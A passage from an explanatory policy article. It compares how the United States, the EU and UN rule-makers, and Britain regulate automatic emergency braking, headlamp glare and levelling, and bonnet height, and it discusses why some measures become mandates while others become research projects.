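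Brake quotes an estimate that the package could prevent more than 1,700 deaths over 16 years. That is about 106 a year, or about 7% of the roughly 1,600 annual deaths on British roads. Cutting deaths by 65% would mean about 1,000 fewer a year, so most of the reduction would have to come from other parts of the strategy, such as a lower drink-drive limit, or from safer roads and speeds.

The government justifies the requirement on trade grounds as much as on safety. Its press release says the requirement will support growth because manufacturers will meet the same rules across Europe. In January, ETSC's *UK road safety strategy signals long overdue shift* (2026) had welcomed the strategy as a realignment with EU standards. If Britain copies the European requirements unchanged, it will also copy their pedestrian test, which is done in daylight.

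On glare and vehicle size, the strategy instead promises more research into which design features make headlamp glare worse, and work with manufacturers on the growth of vehicles. The RAC's Rod Dennis listed dazzling headlights among the concerns that the strategy addresses, but it commits only to studying them. More research is defensible, because the TRL study could not establish how often lamps exceed the legal limit and reported little confidence in its results on vehicle models. But officials already know that load tilts headlamps, and UN rule-makers extended automatic levelling without waiting for a crash study.

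### Why some measures become law and others become studies

The position in December 2026 is:

| Measure | United States | EU and UN rules | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for vehicles ahead | Required from 2029; proposal to wait until 2031 | Required on new types since 2022 | Decision to require it, July 2026 |
| Braking for pedestrians | Same rule, with dark tests | Required, with daylight tests | Part of the same decision |
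| Adaptive beams | Allowed since 2022 | Allowed since 2006 | Allowed under UN rules |
| Automatic levelling | Not required | Brighter lamps now; new types from 2027 | Follows UN rules |
| Headlamp height | Under review | Capped, with aim tied to height | Follows UN rules; research on glare |
| Bonnet height | No limit | No limit | No limit; talks with carmakers |

Officials often say they follow the evidence, and for rear-end crashes they have. Researchers found that automatic emergency braking (AEB) cuts those crashes by about half. Police record the crashes in large numbers, and regulators can use track tests to distinguish good systems from bad ones. They have none of these advantages with glare. Police rarely record it, and people disagree about how much glare counts as harm.

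Evidence does not fully explain these choices, though. When NHTSA included tests in the dark in its braking rule, no crash study had shown that any system saved pedestrians on unlit roads. The agency relied on the scale of the problem and on track results from a few good cars. No regulator has proposed a limit on front-end height, although Tyndall estimates that one would prevent more than twice as many pedestrian deaths as NHTSA expects its braking rule to prevent. Tyndall's estimate could be much too high, but even half of it would match NHTSA's.

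What carmakers already sell seems to matter more to regulators. Most new cars had some AEB before NHTSA required it, so the rule mostly required companies to improve a product they already advertised. The British package covers equipment that carmakers must fit for the EU anyway. A limit on bonnet height would require new bodies for some of the industry's most profitable vehicles, and no supplier makes money from a lower bonnet. Carmakers also fought the American AEB rule, so their interests may affect how strict a mandate is and when it starts more than whether regulators adopt one.

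Regulators also need less evidence to allow something than to require it. NHTSA permitted adaptive beams without estimating how many lives they would save, since a company that doubts their value can leave them off. A cap on headlamp height would impose costs on everyone it covers, and American law would require NHTSA to show that the cap meets a need for safety. The crash evidence for that is thin because lower lamps have a shorter reach, which could cancel much of the benefit. NHTSA could more easily justify tying headlamp aim to height, which it could present as part of the alignment with UN rules.

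Treaties limit what Britain can do alone. A country that applies a UN vehicle regulation has to accept cars that another member has approved under it, so British ministers can't simply ban high-mounted headlamps that meet the UN rule. They can try to persuade the other members to change the rule, but they need data to do that. A research project on glare is therefore a sensible first step if the government takes the results to the UN forum. Otherwise it only delays the decision. The same treaties make it easy for Britain to adopt requirements that the rest of Europe already has.

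The United States does not face that constraint because its carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Its vehicle agency, NHTSA, writes standards for new vehicles, but states and cities are responsible for setting speed limits, lighting crossings and inspecting older vehicles' headlamps. No single agency therefore weighs better braking against better-lit crossings.
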